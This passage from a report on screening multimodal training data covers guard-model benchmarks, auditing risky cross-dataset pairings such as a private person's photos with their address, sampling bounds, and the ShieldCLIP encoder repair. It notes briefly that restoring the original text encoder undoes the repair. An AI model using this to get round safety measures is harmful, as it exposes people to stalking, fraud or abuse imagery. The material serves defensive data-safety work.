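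| MuTox audio alone | 45.4 | 35.2 |

The audio average is misleading. Two of the five audio tests use harmful requests made to chatbots, and both models scored close to 100 on them. One of these tests, AdvBench, contains only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100. MuTox, Meta's collection of speech clips, looks much more like a training collection, and the guard model scored only 45.4 on it even though MuTox was part of its training data.

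The image score also probably overstates performance on a raw scrape, because four of the five image test sets come from the same sources as the training data. Such a scrape will contain kinds of image that those sources lack.

GuardReasoner-Omni also learned to classify harm from the labels in existing datasets. The tests measure agreement with similar labels, so they don't show how well the model would follow a policy a developer had just written. It was built to check conversations, and a training image has no user request to interpret. Its written reasons could help a reviewer spot a misunderstanding, though a model can generate a sensible reason for a wrong verdict.

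The smaller version scored 86.2 overall against 86.4 for the larger one, so a developer could use the smaller one to save computing power. Even the smaller model would still be slow to write out reasons for a billion items, so it should run after the faster checks.

### Looking for dangerous combinations

A guard model that checks one item at a time would let through all three items about the woman in hiding. Nobody appears to have published an audit of such combinations across unpaired collections, so the procedure below is a proposal.

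The screener first lists subjects that are acceptable apart but dangerous together:

| In the images or audio | In the text | Possible harm from the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a private person | Their address | Stalking |
| Ordinary pictures of children | Sexual writing about adults | Sexual images of children |
| Recordings of a person's voice | The names of their relatives and bank | Fraud by telephone |
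| The inside of a particular school | Its daily timetable | Planning an attack |

Machine captions, embedding search or a guard model can then estimate how much of each subject each collection contains. If both subjects in a combination are present across the collections, the developer removes the one that is easier to find or less useful. Creţu and colleagues discuss advice for image generators to remove either the children or the adult sexual content, and this step extends that advice across collections.

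People have to write the list of concept pairs to check, because existing lists of harmful concepts leave out harmless things like timetables. The list also has to be selective, because pairing all 578 concepts in the taxonomy behind *ShieldCLIP* across two collections would give 334,084 combinations. Pairing its 28 broad categories would give a manageable 784, but categories such as "violence" and "weapons" are far too broad to identify a person at risk.

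Finding combinations that concern the same person is harder. Comparing every image in a set of a billion with every page in a set of a billion would take $10^{18}$ comparisons, so the screener needs something that appears in both the image and the page, such as a name on a badge, a street sign or an account name. A model is also most likely to learn from these links. If the photograph of the woman has no name in it and the newsletter has no description of her, a model trained without pairs is unlikely to connect them, although a user who already knows her name and face could.

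The best way to link an image to its related text may be by web address. A developer who scraped both collections may have taken a photograph and the text around it from the same page, then discarded the connection. If the addresses survive, the screener can match the two again and recover a human-written caption, with the outside information that a machine caption lacks. This takes very little work and is a good reason to keep every item's address, even when the training method doesn't need it.

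The audit itself creates a privacy risk because it links people's faces, names and addresses in a file that the woman's ex-husband would want. The developer should run the comparison in a restricted system, keep only the decision about each item, and delete the links.

### What a clean sample proves

After filtering, a screener can estimate what remains by checking a random sample. Suppose the share of targets in the collection is $p$. The chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

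$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no targets among 3,000 items checked, the upper bound on the share of targets is about 0.1%. In a collection of a billion items, that allows up to about a million targets. Finding one target would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 1.6 million targets in the same collection.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every target. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the upper bound rises to about 1.25 million. Each collection also needs its own sample. Splitting the 3,000 equally between images, text and audio leaves 1,000 for each and triples the bound to 0.3%.

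Larger samples soon become impractical. About one in 2.6 million links in LAION-5B pointed to suspected CSAM. To show with the same confidence that a target was no more common than that, a reviewer would have to check nearly 7.8 million items and find no examples. At ten seconds each, this would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. If the target were CSAM, only an organisation with the legal right to view it could do the checking.

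Finding rare harms therefore requires targeted samples. Suppose a billion items contain 1,000 targets, and an embedding search picks out a million suspicious items that include 500 of them. A random sample of 3,000 items has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one target if drawn from the whole collection, and a 78% chance if drawn from the suspicious million.

A screener needs both kinds of sample because the targeted one can't show how many targets are in the other 999 million items. It is also best to choose the suspicious items with a different tool from the one that did the filtering. If CLIP did both, the check would miss the same items that CLIP misread during filtering.

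Two detectors can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose that, after reviewers have confirmed the flags, the first has found $n_1$ targets, the second $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same. If the detectors make independent errors, the total is about

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But detectors tend to miss the same items, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum. In the test by Kireev and colleagues, the image detector found 64.1% of the 1,675 children's pictures, the caption detector found 45.9%, and both found 34.7%. The formula gives a total of about 1,420 pictures, which implies that the two detectors together missed about 160, when they actually missed about 414.

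An audit that samples single items will not reveal a dangerous combination, however large the sample. It would classify the photograph, the newsletter and the phone-in individually as acceptable and find no targets.

### Repairing the shared space after training

Screening will miss some harmful material, so a developer may also want to repair the finished encoder. ShieldCLIP, a recent attempt to do this for CLIP, changes how the encoder represents harmful images and text without retraining the model from scratch.

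Poppi and colleagues started with 195,000 ordinary captioned photographs. A language model rewrote each caption around a harmful concept, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption. "A chef slicing a melon" might become "a chef stabbing a waiter", with an image to match. An earlier version of the method, Safe-CLIP, treated everything generated this way as unsafe. ShieldCLIP gives each caption and image its own label, because many turned out to be harmless:

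| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

Let $E$ be the encoder in training and $E_0$ a frozen copy of the original. For a safe item $x$ and an unsafe item $\bar{x}$ made from it, the two basic losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}=-\cos\big(E(x),E_0(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{redirect}}=-\cos\big(E(\bar{x}),E_0(x)\big)$$

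The first loss keeps safe items in their original positions. The second moves the stabbing example to the melon example's original position. When only one half of a generated pair is unsafe, a further loss moves that half towards the safe one without moving the safe one. When both halves are unsafe, another loss keeps them matched as they move.

The team then used the new text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran the model on I2P, a set of 4,700 prompts from real users that tend to produce unsafe images. Training both versions of the method on both datasets separates the effect of the new data from that of the new losses.

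| Encoder | Training data | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 38.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | Older set | 21.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | New set | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | Older set | 7.4% |
| ShieldCLIP | New set | 3.5% |

The two changes helped about equally. Keeping the new data and losses but labelling everything generated as unsafe raised the rate from 3.5% to 6.7%, so the separate labels matter. The result also doesn't depend on the classifiers used to label the training data. When measured with LlavaGuard, which wasn't used for the labelling, the rate fell from 24.8% to 1.8%.

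The repair made the model worse at some other tasks. ShieldCLIP recognised 79.5% of photographs in a test of food dishes, compared with 88.1% for the original, though it did slightly better on a test with 100 everyday categories. Image quality also fell on a standard measure. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 86% of those for text and 81% of those for images, so the repair presumably moved some harmless items and left some harmful ones in place. Given an unsafe image as a query, ShieldCLIP still returned unsafe text 20.8% of the time on its own test set.

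The main difficulty in applying ShieldCLIP to unpaired training is that it learned from pairs, as did the model it was built on. A developer could generate pairs for the repair alone, as the team did, but nobody has tested this on an encoder trained without pairs. ShieldCLIP also doesn't cover audio.

The repair also leaves the generator's own weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model could put the original text encoder back and still get Stable Diffusion to draw the stabbing. This matters less for a model that stays on a company's servers.

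### What the European Union requires developers to disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these checks a developer has used. The EU's AI Act requires a training-data summary that is meant to help. The European Commission's page for the summary lists no template newer than the July 2025 one.

Section 3.2 of the template, on illegal content, requires only a general description of the provider's measures. The European Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. Such measures are "advisable" under the template where illegal content is likely, so a provider must describe its screening, but the template doesn't require it to screen. Other laws still apply to the material.

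Providers give one answer in this section for the whole model, although other parts of the template cover text, images, video and audio separately. A provider could describe a good text filter without saying whether anyone had screened the audio. The section does not cover lawful but unsuitable data, or data selection meant to make a model more capable. For example, Meta's selection of images resembling approved ones would probably not count.

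Providers have to disclose synthetic training data, but they don't have to disclose the use of AI to clean or enrich a dataset. The template mentions text descriptions of images as an example of this exempt use, so a developer who captioned a billion images for screening would not have to report the captions as synthetic data.

The rules only partly cover pretrained models. A developer who modifies someone else's general-purpose model has to summarise only the new data and link to the original model's summary where one is available. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so the original summary may not be available until then. A small image classifier that isn't a general-purpose model needs no summary.

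Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement had not yet started. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can demand corrections to a summary, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.
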